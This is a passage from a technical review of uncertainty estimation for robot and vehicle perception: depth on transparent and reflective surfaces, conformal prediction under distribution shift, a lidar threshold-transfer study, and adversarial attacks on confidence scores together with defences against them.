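| Learned variance | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 70 ms |
| Trust3R | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 81 ms |

Even on these scenes, most of the correlations are below 0.5. Learned variance ranked errors better than MASt3R's own confidence on one of the three data sets and slightly worse on the other two.

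Zhu and colleagues also measured uncertainty on transparent and reflective objects, which few other studies have done. On 32 scenes from the 2024 TRICKY challenge, MASt3R's confidence had an AUROC of 0.45 and Trust3R's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.48, both slightly worse than guessing. Their FPR95 values were 91% and 88%, respectively.

These figures measure how well each score picks out pixels in a narrow band along the edges of the marked objects, not pixels with wrong depth. The test counted every other pixel as normal, including those in the middle of a glass pane, so a score that correctly rose over the whole pane would be counted as a false alarm everywhere except at the edge. The results therefore show that neither score singles out the edges of glass, but not whether either one rises where the distances on glass are wrong.

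Pictures of scenes, such as posters and printed sheets, can also make a network predict the depicted depth instead of the depth of the physical surface. Karim and colleagues used disagreement among twelve networks to predict when a network's error would be larger inside the picture than around it. Disagreement was a weak predictor, with an AUROC of 0.62 for printed sheets and 0.60 for posters, even though the networks come from seven architecture families and so differ far more than the members of a typical deep ensemble.

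A classifier trained on past failures did better. It combined the network's confidence with other signals, including evidence from a second camera, and reached an AUROC of 0.86 on networks and scenes it had not seen. Its AUROC fell to about 0.70 within a single type of image, so part of its success came from telling image types apart.

Learned uncertainty can rise on glass, at least in a network that also receives depth readings. *UA-Depth* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for robot arms that takes a colour image and a depth camera's flawed readings, then refines the distances and their uncertainty together over several steps. In example images from data sets the network had not trained on, uncertainty is high where depth is unreliable on transparent and shiny objects. Giving less weight to uncertain points also improved predicted grasps. The depth camera probably helps,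 because its readings on glass have holes and noise that a colour image doesn't show.

### Training with better labels

Computer-generated images avoid the sensor problem because the software stores the position of every surface. Wen and colleagues generated 15,300 images of indoor scenes, with some objects randomly changed to glass, and recorded the distance to each surface that a camera ray crossed. Further training on these images raised the accuracy of one network, Metric3D V2, from 80.3% to 89.5% on pairs of points and from 55.1% to 75.2% on groups of four.

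The network still ordered about one pair in ten incorrectly, so a monitor would still have errors to catch. Correct labels should also help the monitor catch them, because a network that keeps misjudging glass in training would learn to predict a large variance for it under the learned-variance loss. Wen and colleagues tested only the order of the points, so their results don't show whether this happens.

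Fan and colleagues train on real photographs without distance labels. They keep the camera and the object still and change only what shows through the glass or in the mirror. Since the surface has not moved, the loss penalises differences in predicted distance between the photographs. A network could avoid this penalty by predicting the same distance everywhere, so a second loss keeps its predictions outside the object close to those of the original network.

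On Booster's transparent and mirror surfaces, this training cut the root-mean-square error of Depth Anything V2 by 37.7% and that of VGGT, another foundation model, by 18.2%. Results for Metric3D V2 were mixed. On Fan and colleagues' own test images, the training reduced Depth Anything V2's error by 22.9% on the target surfaces but increased it by 19.0% over the whole image.

### Finding the glass and predicting several depths

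Another approach is to locate glass and mirrors with a segmenter before estimating their distance. *Learning Depth Estimation for Transparent and Mirror Surfaces* (2023) paints over these regions in training images so that an existing depth network treats them as solid, then uses the resulting distances as training labels. In *Reflection-aware Generative Novel View Synthesis* (2026), masking the mirror made several networks consistently reconstruct it as a flat surface. Without the mask, one of them tended to reconstruct the mirror as a hole, and Depth Anything 3 alternated between a hole and a surface.

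This approach depends on finding the mirror. Karim and colleagues found that one segmenter marked 96.7% of the mirrors in the 123 mirror photographs with one set of trained weights, but only 40.7% with another. All the photographs contain mirrors, so the test doesn't measure how often the segmenter would mistake an open doorway for one.

A network can also predict several distances for the same pixel, such as one for a window and one for the room behind it. Wen and colleagues' first such networks ordered about 70% of point pairs correctly across all layers. *SeeGroup* (2026) extends this approach, and *Modeling Depth Ambiguity* (2026) represents each pixel's depth as a mixture of several possible depths.

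The benefit of a mixture is clearest when a network assigns equal probability to 2 metres and 5 metres. A single distance with a variance would give a mean of 3.5 metres and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, which describes neither surface well. A mixture keeps both distances, so a planner can brake for the nearer one. But if the network assigns almost all the probability to 5 metres, as it may after training on wrong labels, the mixture is as misleading as a single distance.

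### Moving the camera and declining to answer

Karim and colleagues built a system that generates several explanations for an image region, such as an opening, a screen or a mirror. It predicts what the camera would see under each explanation after a small movement, then chooses a movement that would tell the explanations apart. If no available movement would do so, the system abstains.

The system rejected 75.8% of surfaces in the mirror regions of indoor videos. This reduced the share of all surfaces that were accepted despite being more than 10% off from 35.3% to 5.0%. These figures imply that the system caught 86% of the errors, but also rejected about 70% of the surfaces that the networks had placed within 10% of the true distance. About one in five of the surfaces it accepted was still more than 10% off.

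The system would often decline at real openings too. In a simulated test that included perfectly clear glass panes, it declined every scene with a real opening, because a clear pane and an opening look the same from every position. When the simulated glass reflected a little light, the system could identify 48% of the openings by moving.

A visible reflection of the robot helps with mirrors as well. Karim and colleagues fixed a small light to the camera for a recording of a wall mirror, then checked whether the light's reflection appeared where a mirror would put it. The system decided correctly in 87.7% of cases with the best choice of movement and in 33.3% with random movement. The test covered only 27 regions of one recording, so it shows that the cue can work but gives little evidence of how well it would work in other rooms.

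## Conformal prediction and how shift breaks its guarantee

Engineers usually choose a monitor's threshold on recorded data, with no guarantee about the error rate in use. Conformal prediction chooses thresholds in a way that gives such a guarantee. It outputs a prediction set, such as a range of distances or a list of classes, instead of a single answer. The guarantee is for coverage, or how often the set contains the truth. It holds for any network, however badly it estimates its own uncertainty, but only if new data resemble the calibration data.

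### The procedure

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe it for a network that predicts a number:

1. Set aside *n* labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Give each example a score that grows with the network's error, such as the absolute difference between the prediction $\hat y$ and the truth *y*.
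3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and take as the threshold $\hat q$ the *k*-th smallest score, where
$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score would be at most $\hat q$. With the score in step 2, this is the range from $\hat y-\hat q$ to $\hat y+\hat q$.

Suppose engineers calibrate a depth network on 99 images and accept a 10% error rate. Then *k* is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.6 metres and the network later predicts 9 metres, the output is a range from 8.4 to 9.6 metres.

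The guarantee comes from ranking the errors of all 100 images. If the new image is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true distance.

A stricter target needs more calibration data. For an error rate of 0.1%, *k* would be 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the threshold is infinite and the range includes every distance. A finite threshold at this error rate requires at least 999 calibration examples.

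If the robot drives into fog and a quarter of its errors exceed 0.6 metres, coverage drops to 75%, but the robot still reports ranges of plus or minus 0.6 metres. The output doesn't show the drop, because detecting it would require the true distances.

For classification, one common version adds classes to the set, from most to least probable, until their combined probability reaches a calibrated threshold. The network's own confidence therefore determines the size of the set. For the flat grey crate in the earlier example, the set might contain only "road". Even a larger set could not contain the correct class, because the network has no class for crates.

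### Exchangeability

The counting argument assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If the calibration set is ninety-nine clear images and the new image is foggy, exchangeability fails because the foggy image is more likely than the others to have a large error.

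A robot's data can violate this assumption even in constant weather. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that a robot's observations form a time series whose distribution can change. Consecutive frames also show the same objects, so a wall misjudged in one frame is likely to be misjudged in the next.

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over new inputs. With 99 calibration examples and a 10% target error rate, coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. An unlucky set might give 85% coverage for as long as the robot uses it.

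### What an average can hide

Suppose 1% of the people a vehicle meets use wheelchairs, and its prediction sets never contain the correct answer for them. If coverage is 91% for everyone else, overall coverage is 0.99 × 91%, or about 90.1%, which still satisfies a 90% guarantee.

A guarantee for each input would solve this, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can give a useful one for continuous inputs without assumptions about the data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same limit in a new way. Two camera images are almost never identical, so the calibration data contain no repeated trials of any one image.

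Engineers can get a guarantee for each group by calibrating the groups separately. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, do this for each class of road user. They cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration examples per class, but their rarer classes have fewer. An object's true class is also unknown during driving, so they first predict a set of likely classes, then use the largest margin any of them needs. Separate calibration works only for groups that engineers have thought of and labelled, so it would not help with fallen crates.

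### Boxes and obstacles with a margin

In object detection, the usual aim is a box that contains the whole object. The score measures how far each side of the true box lies outside the predicted one, and the software adds the threshold to each side as a margin. To keep the total error rate below α, the software calibrates each side at α/4. The table shows how often the enlarged boxes contained the whole object.

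| Task | Target | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Railway signals | 90% | 89.4% to 92.1% |
| Airport runways | 70% | 73.9% to 77.1% |
| Road users, KITTI | 60% | 75% |
| Road users, BDD100K | 60% | 74% |
| Road users, CODA | 60% | 72% |

*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) reports the railway result. Before enlargement, only 10.6% of the boxes contained the whole signal. The 89.4% is consistent with the guarantee, which allows some variation between data sets.

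*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the predicted runway boxes in a system that helps aircraft land. The system crops the image to the box, then looks for the corners of the runway, so a box that cuts off a corner can spoil the estimate of the aircraft's position. The average margin added was only 7 to 12 pixels per side. Measured coverage was above the target, probably because errors on different sides often occur in the same box, while the α/4 rule allows for the worst case, in which they never do.

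The other three rows are from Ries and colleagues, who trained a detector on BDD100K and also tested it on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. Before the CODA test, they recalibrated the margins on other CODA images, so only the detector faced a shift. The result shows that fresh calibration works for a detector in unfamiliar scenes, but it doesn't show that the guarantee survives a shift between calibration and testing.

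They also divided each error by the network's predicted standard deviation, so that uncertain boxes got wider margins. On CODA, this raised the average overlap between enlarged and true boxes from 45% to 51%, but coverage fell from 72% to 70%. A learned uncertainty can therefore make the sets tighter on average even if it misses some errors.

The railway figures cover only signals that the detector found. The researchers warn that a guarantee about a few boxes is of little use if the detector misses many objects.

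#### Obstacles passed to a planner

In *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), a walking robot crosses rooms full of chairs. A network draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs, and a planner steers around them. A margin calibrated on the robot's past runs can fail because adding it to the boxes changes the robot's path. The robot then sees the chairs from new positions, where the network may make larger errors.

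To avoid this problem, Dixit and colleagues calibrate on whole rooms:

1. Collect about 400 rooms, real or simulated, in which the true positions of the obstacles are known.
2. Run the network from many positions in each room.
3. Find the smallest margin that makes the boxes enclose every visible obstacle from all those positions. This margin is the room's score.
4. Apply the quantile formula to the scores, and add the resulting margin to every box in a new room.

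Each room contributes one score based on its worst position, so the guarantee does not depend on the robot's path. A target of safety in 85% of rooms gave a margin of 0.73 metres on each side. This makes a chair 0.5 metres wide almost 2 metres wide on the robot's map. The robot can still get through because it treats space as occupied only if the enlarged boxes have contained it in every view, so the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves.

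In 30 real arrangements of chairs, the robot was safe in 90% of trials. A version calibrated on the average over rooms and positions had a margin of only 0.02 metres. It mistook part of an obstacle for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

Dixit and colleagues attribute the difference to the shift in the robot's positions. Part of it may arise simply because the second version's target applies to a single view, while a trial contains many. If each view were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, only 4% of trials with 20 views would have no error.

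Thirty trials are too few to tell a true safety rate of 90% from one of 85%. The guarantee assumes that obstacles don't move and that new rooms resemble the calibration rooms.

### What happens outside the calibrated conditions

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* measures the effect of moving a threshold to new conditions. It uses conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of a coverage error. Here the loss is the share of objects in an image that the detector misses at a given confidence cut-off. The rule picks the highest cut-off that satisfies

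$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on *n* calibration images. The second term allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the new image. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the measured average can be at most 19.2%.

The researchers set a limit of 20% for a YOLOv8 detector on two sets of driving images, DAWN and BDD100K.

| Images used to choose the cut-off | Images used to test it | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
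|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, each type of weather separately | Same weather | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| DAWN, all weather together | Fog | 25.1% | – |
| BDD100K, clear days | Night | 28% to 36% | – |
| BDD100K, each night condition separately | Same night condition | Within 20% | 43 to 117 |

With a single cut-off for all weather, including fog in the calibration data was not enough to keep fog within the limit. The limit held on average over the whole mixture, but fog exceeded it in 98% of 200 random splits of the data.

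Separate calibration restored the limit at night, but with up to 117 false alarms per image. A planner that brakes for every box could not use such output. Limits below about 11% to 18% may be impossible to meet at any cut-off, because the detector never detects that share of objects.

The guarantee also breaks in medical imaging. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), coverage met its target on familiar images but not on tissue slides from a different source. Coverage also depended on the mix of classes, since the guarantee does not apply to each class separately. For a vehicle, that mix might change on moving from a motorway to a town centre with many more pedestrians, even if each pedestrian looks the same as before.

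### Repairs and what they need

The most direct fix is to recalibrate. For the tissue slides, recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new source restored coverage. A vehicle with a separate threshold for each condition must also recognise which condition it is in, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that its camera-based weather estimators did not isolate fog.

#### Reweighting for a known shift

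If engineers know how the inputs will change, they can give more weight to the calibration examples that will become more common. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight as

$$w(x)=\frac{dP_{\text{test}}(x)}{dP(x)}$$

which is how much more likely the input *x* is in use than in calibration. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration images show fog, but fog will make up half of the images in use. Each foggy image then gets a weight of 50 and each clear one a weight of about 0.5. The threshold becomes a quantile of the weighted scores, so ten foggy images determine half the result.

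This method assumes that the relation between image and truth stays the same, and that engineers know the weights or can estimate them well. Barber and colleagues note that the weights are hard to estimate for images because they compare distributions with many dimensions. If no calibration image shows fog, the method has no foggy images to give more weight to.

#### Bounds without exchangeability

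Other work proves limits on how far coverage can fall when the data are not exchangeable. The simplest bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution, coverage can fall by at most the distance between that distribution and the distribution of new scores. In the fog example, the chance of an error above 0.6 metres rose from 10% to 25%, so the distance is at least 0.15. If the distance were 0.4, the bound would guarantee only 50% coverage.

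Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound that gives each calibration example a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{loss of coverage}\le\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the sequence of scores and the same sequence after the new example swaps places with example *i*. If the data drift slowly, recent examples have a small $d_i$. Engineers can then tighten the bound by giving old examples less weight, such as by multiplying the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. On Australian electricity data, this weighting kept coverage close to the 90% target during a period when the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below it.

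For a robot, these distances are unknown. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls total variation impractical to estimate without knowing the probability densities. The bound based on total variation can also be far too pessimistic. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which this bound allows coverage to fall by 2, although it cannot fall by more than 1. A tighter bound, based on the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, still gives a useful guarantee in that example.

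#### Preparing for the worst case

Engineers can also make the prediction sets large enough for a range of possible shifts. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target in some mixtures of 26 groups of images. The worst-case threshold over all groups met the target in every mixture but made the sets much larger than necessary. The paper's own methods avoid most of this excess by adapting the threshold to the mixture, but they still assume that new data are a mixture of known groups.

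*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead requires the user to specify the size of the shift with two numbers. On wildlife photographs from new camera sites, the best values gave 90% coverage with prediction sets of about 7 out of 182 species. But finding those values required labelled photographs from the new sites, and values that were too large made the sets larger than necessary.

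#### Online adjustment

If the true value is known soon after each prediction, software can keep adjusting the threshold. Barber and colleagues describe a method by Gibbs and Candès that compares recent coverage with the target and corrects for the difference. A simple rule like this could raise the depth threshold by 0.09 metres after each range that misses the true depth and lower it by 0.01 metres after each range that contains it. The threshold stays level on average only when 10% of the ranges miss.

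This rule needs no assumption about how the data change, but its guarantee applies only to the long-run average. If fog suddenly raised the required threshold from 0.6 to 1.5 metres, the rule would need at least ten misses to reach the new threshold, and a vehicle could collide with something in that time.

Getting feedback is the greater difficulty. A system that predicts where a car will be in two seconds can check its prediction two seconds later. But a robot that mistakes a mirror for an opening may detect the mistake only when it hits the glass, and a vehicle that drives past an undetected pedestrian may never detect it. If the software treats the lack of a correction as a success, it will lower the threshold when it should raise it.

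### Moving a lidar threshold to new conditions

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026) is the most direct test in driving of whether an uncertainty threshold that meets a safety target in one condition also meets it in another. The study supports analyses under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation.

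The experiment used two deep ensembles of four PointPillars lidar networks each, one trained on KITTI and the other on nuScenes. A car counted as a detection only if at least three of the four networks found it. Each ensemble gave two uncertainty scores. The spatial score is one minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes, so it rises when the networks disagree about a car's position or size. The existence score is one minus the networks' average confidence, with zero confidence for a network that found nothing.

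The target limits the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts. Patel and Jung compute this share in each frame and then average over frames. A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero.

#### Choosing the threshold with Learn then Test

They chose thresholds by a procedure named after the paper that introduced it, *Learn then Test* (2021):

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance, from strict to lenient.
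2. Start with the strictest and test the hypothesis that its share of wrong detections exceeds the limit.
3. If the data reject that hypothesis at an error probability of 5%, move on to the next candidate.
4. Stop at the first candidate that fails, and use the last one that passed.

The chosen threshold then meets the limit with at least 95% probability. The fixed order matters because testing many candidates and picking any that passed would raise the probability of approving a bad one by chance. Like conformal prediction, the procedure assumes independent data from a single distribution, so the guarantee does not extend to new conditions.

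Patel and Jung therefore tested each threshold on data from another condition. They set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance for the share of wrong detections, along with exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. They classed a target as applicable in the other condition if a confidence interval for that share lay entirely below the limit, not applicable if it lay entirely above, and not determined otherwise.

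#### AUROC can stay high when the limit fails

The table shows four transfers in which a threshold chosen to meet a 10% limit exceeded that limit in the new condition, if each frame is treated as independent.

| Transfer | Uncertainty score | AUROC | Wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
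| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

The uncertainty score's AUROC for separating wrong detections from correct ones fell at greater distances. It did not fall in rain, but the per-frame share of wrong accepted detections rose from 0.09 to 0.17.

This is possible because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. Pooled over all frames, the share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 12% to 17%. In clear weather, 33% of detections were wrong before rejection, so a pooled share of 12% means the threshold accepted wrong detections at about 0.28 times the rate of correct ones. If this ratio stays the same while wrong detections rise to 42% before rejection, the pooled share becomes 17%, so more frequent errors are enough to explain the pooled increase. The per-frame share rose further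 because the wrong detections were spread differently over the frames.

The rain scenes come from only 24 recordings. They also differ from the other scenes in location and traffic, so the study does not show that rain itself caused the change.

The transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed for another reason. The KITTI networks agreed more closely with one another, so their spatial scores were lower for the same quality of detection. The transferred threshold accepted about 25% of wrong detections on KITTI, versus 8% on nuScenes, even though AUROC was much higher on KITTI. Because the networks were trained separately for each data set, this result doesn't show how a threshold would perform if the same detector were used in a new place.

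#### Meeting the limit by rejecting most cars

At the 1% limit, transferred thresholds that met the target kept at most 29% of correct detections. Some kept almost none, which meets the target automatically because an empty frame counts as zero. For a planner that received so few of the detected cars, the rejected cars would be more dangerous than false ones. Patel and Jung recommend a second target for missed objects.

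This loss came mainly from the 1% limit rather than the transfer. Even thresholds chosen in the new condition itself kept a median of at most 33% of correct detections. The limit was very strict for these detectors, since at least 19% of their detections were wrong before rejection in every condition in the table.

#### Frames or recordings

The study covers eight transfers with two uncertainty scores, and repeats each with five random splits of the data. When Patel and Jung treated every frame as independent, 168 of the 240 outcomes in the main comparison were conclusive. But annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same position, so ten frames of one badly detected car provide less evidence than ten independent frames would.

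Counting each recorded sequence as one unit left only 5 of the 240 outcomes conclusive. All five showed that a threshold met the exploratory limit of 10% on nuScenes, so none showed a failure. The increase seen in rain is therefore real in these recordings, but the study cannot establish, at its stated error probability, that it would appear in others.

The detectors also limit how widely the results apply. All had the same architecture, and the researchers trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual time. These networks found 40% of the annotated cars.

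### The rule of three

The shortage of conclusive results follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a threshold lets a wrong detection through in slightly more than 1% of independent recordings. The chance of seeing none in *n* recordings is about $0.99^n$. To rule out such a threshold with an error probability of 5%, this chance must be at most 0.05. In general, for a limit α and an error probability δ,

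$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}\approx\frac{3}{\alpha}\quad\text{for }\delta=0.05$$

The rule of three is named for the 3 in its formula, which comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, very close to −3. For a limit of 1%, the exact calculation requires 299 recordings with no wrong accepted detections. Patel and Jung need another 368 to test the threshold in the new condition with an error probability of 2.5%. If any recording contains an error, more recordings are needed.

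The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings and KITTI's has 45, too few in either case to show that a threshold meets the 1% limit. Each half of the data contained at most 12 rainy recordings. Even if all 12 had no errors, they would only show that the share of wrong detections in rain is below about 22%.

Stricter limits need proportionally more data. For each condition in which the vehicle will drive, choosing a threshold takes 2,995 error-free recordings at a limit of 0.1% and about 30,000 at 0.01%. Reducing the error probability takes much less additional data. At the 1% limit, lowering it from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of recordings only from 299 to 528.

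## Attacks that change the prediction and its uncertainty together

The guarantees in the previous section assume that nobody chooses the inputs to defeat the system. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network give a wrong output, often with changes too small for a person to notice.

An uncertainty score gives little protection against an attacker who can alter the input, because the score comes from the same input and the same network as the prediction. In a segmenter, for example, the logits determine both the label and the confidence, so an attacker who can change which logit is largest can often widen its margin too. Dropout passes and ensemble members make this harder, but they all still process the altered image. An adversary can search for errors on which all members agree, which occur only by accident in natural inputs.

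### What the attacker can change and know

A digital attack alters the pixel values after the camera has recorded them, which on a vehicle requires access to the data stream. A physical attack alters the scene, for example with a printed patch on a sign, and has to keep working as distance, viewing angle and light change. Most measurements of attacks on uncertainty use digital attacks, so they show how far an attacker can move an uncertainty score under favourable conditions.

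Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the network's design and weights. In a black-box attack, they can only observe the network's outputs, or they alter an image to fool other networks and rely on it fooling the target too.

### False certainty and false doubt

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks that lower uncertainty from attacks that raise it. Suppose a monitor flags any traffic sign read with confidence below 0.90. The network reads one sign correctly with confidence 0.98 and another wrongly with 0.70, so the monitor flags only the error. If an attacker lowers the first score to 0.60 and raises the second to 0.96, the monitor flags the correct reading and accepts the wrong one. Neither label has changed, so accuracy would be unchanged.

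*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) measured both harms on a German traffic sign classifier that was right 97% of the time. Without changing its predicted labels, black-box attacks lowered its average confidence from 0.98 to 0.59 or raised it to 0.998. The lower average means that at least a third of the outputs had confidence below 0.90. A vehicle that brakes or hands over control below that threshold would repeatedly do so for signs it had read correctly. False doubt was also easier to create. From a starting confidence of about 0.90, lowering the score by 10 points took roughly an eighth as many queries to the network as raising it by 10 points.

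False certainty raised the calibration error only from 1.9% to 2.9%, compared with 39.6% for false doubt, because nearly all the labels were right and high confidence suited them. The danger is that a monitor can no longer pick out the 3% that were wrong. The calibration error barely reflects this because it averages over all outputs.

An object detector discards boxes that score below its cut-off, so falsely low confidence can cause a missed object instead of a needless stop. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested attacks on person detectors at several cut-offs.

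| Detector | Lowest cut-off tested | Attacks that succeeded | Highest cut-off tested | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.1 | 67% | 0.7 | 84% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 0.1 | 35% | 0.7 | 69% |
| GDINO-Tiny | 0.1 | 5% | 0.4 | 81% |

Raising the confidence cut-off made every detector in the study easier to attack. Lowering it helps, but also lets through more false detections, as described in the section on missed objects.

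### How far error detection falls in classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked ImageNet classifiers while leaving their predicted labels unchanged. Their main measure, which Jaeger and colleagues also prefer, is the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all thresholds. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this average would equal the network's overall error rate, so a higher value means errors tend to have higher confidence than correct outputs. The table shows black-box attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.5% or 5% of its range.

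| Uncertainty method | Overall error rate | No attack | Up to 0.5% | Up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| Softmax, MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, MobileNetV2, 30 passes | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |

The attacks on ResNet-50 and on the ensemble came from other ResNet-50 networks, which makes them unusually favourable to the attacker. When the attack came from different architectures, the ensemble's figure at the 0.5% limit fell from 27.9% to 18.2%, which is still nearly three times the figure without an attack.

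White-box attacks did more damage with smaller changes. With changes limited to 0.5%, EfficientNet-B0 was wrong on nearly all of the 20% of predictions it was most confident in. A network trained to reject doubtful inputs was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among the outputs it accepted rose from 0.7% to 8.3%.

This attack is limited in practice because the attacker must know which predictions are wrong to raise their confidence. Ledda and colleagues (2023) removed that requirement by lowering the uncertainty of every input they attacked. They mixed familiar CIFAR-10 images with unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100 and altered only the unfamiliar ones. As the changes grew, dropout and ensembles began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. DUQ, the distance-aware network described earlier, also got worse quickly.

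Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single network, and larger ones more so, while Ledda and colleagues ranked an ensemble of five as the least robust method they tested. The studies used different attacks and measures. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well errors ranked below correct outputs, whereas Ledda and colleagues' ranking was based partly on how far the spread between predictions fell. A fixed ensemble probably makes attacks harder without removing the weakness. Obadinma and colleagues found something similar when they paired a ResNet with a vision transformer. An attack built against the transformer alone lowered the pair's average confidence from 0.92 to 0.71, while the same type of attack lowered the transformer's own confidence from 0.88 to 0.40.

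Some uncertainty checks work well until an attacker takes them into account. Ledda and colleagues describe an early defence that used dropout variance to detect adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. It caught 96% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate. A later attack designed to evade the check succeeded 98% of the time, although it needed large changes to the images.

### Segmenters and depth networks

The best evidence that uncertainty can reveal attacks comes from street scenes. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) attacked five segmenters trained on Cityscapes and used the entropy of the predictions and related scores to tell attacked images from clean ones. On average, they classified 89% of images correctly as attacked or clean. On one segmenter, detection reached an AUROC of 0.8 or more even for attacks that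 erased a single class, such as pedestrians, and left most of the image unchanged.

The 89% figure relies on the best threshold for each test, whereas a vehicle would need a threshold chosen in advance. The attacks were also designed to change only the labels, not the uncertainty. Maag and colleagues assume that the attacker may know everything about the segmenter but nothing about the detection method. The same assumption failed for the dropout check. Even under this assumption, their method was weak against one strong attack that left large areas of the image wrongly labelled with low uncertainty.

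Ledda and colleagues (2023) directly attacked the uncertainty estimates of a segmentation network with dropout, designed for everyday photographs. In their example images, both the spread between passes and the entropy fell across the whole picture, including at object edges, where uncertainty is normally high. When they instead forced wrong labels over a large region, uncertainty did not fall as far. Producing a wrong label with low uncertainty may therefore be harder than lowering uncertainty alone, at least for a given size of change to the image.

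Published results on attacks against depth networks concern distance rather than uncertainty. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, made a network place a car 20 metres away at about 80 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a planner using that estimate could allow twice the safe speed, as with the misjudged wall in the first section. The network would compute any predicted variance from the same altered image, so there is no general reason to expect the variance to rise.

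Adding a second sensor means an attacker has to control more, but combining sensors is not enough protection by itself. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), every camera-radar model tested detected objects less accurately and made larger depth errors as attacks became stronger.

### Adversarial training and corrected scores

Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. It usually needs no extra computation at run time, but it tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. In Obadinma and colleagues' tests, it reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 88% to 79% on CIFAR-100 and from 97.2% to 96.2% on traffic signs.

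Galil and El-Yaniv tested adversarial training on one network and concluded that it does not significantly protect uncertainty estimates. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) were more favourable after testing 23 adversarially trained classifiers in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They prove that, for two classes and under idealised conditions, adversarial training makes a network less confident, so an attacker must raise its confidence further to create false certainty. Most of the classifiers they tested were indeed underconfident.

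The protection was only partial. They measured how well entropy separated CIFAR-10 images from new classes in CIFAR-100. For five of six networks, attacks on images from the new classes lowered the AUROC from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Attacks can make an undefended network more certain about every unfamiliar image than about any familiar one. But a monitor with an AUROC of 0.65 would still miss many errors or raise many false alarms, so the two studies differ less in practice than their conclusions suggest.

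Other defences correct the confidence scores without changing the network. Compression scaling maps low scores to higher ones, and AAA also corrects scores after the network has run. The table shows Obadinma and colleagues' results on traffic signs under an attack that lowers confidence in correct outputs and raises it in wrong ones.

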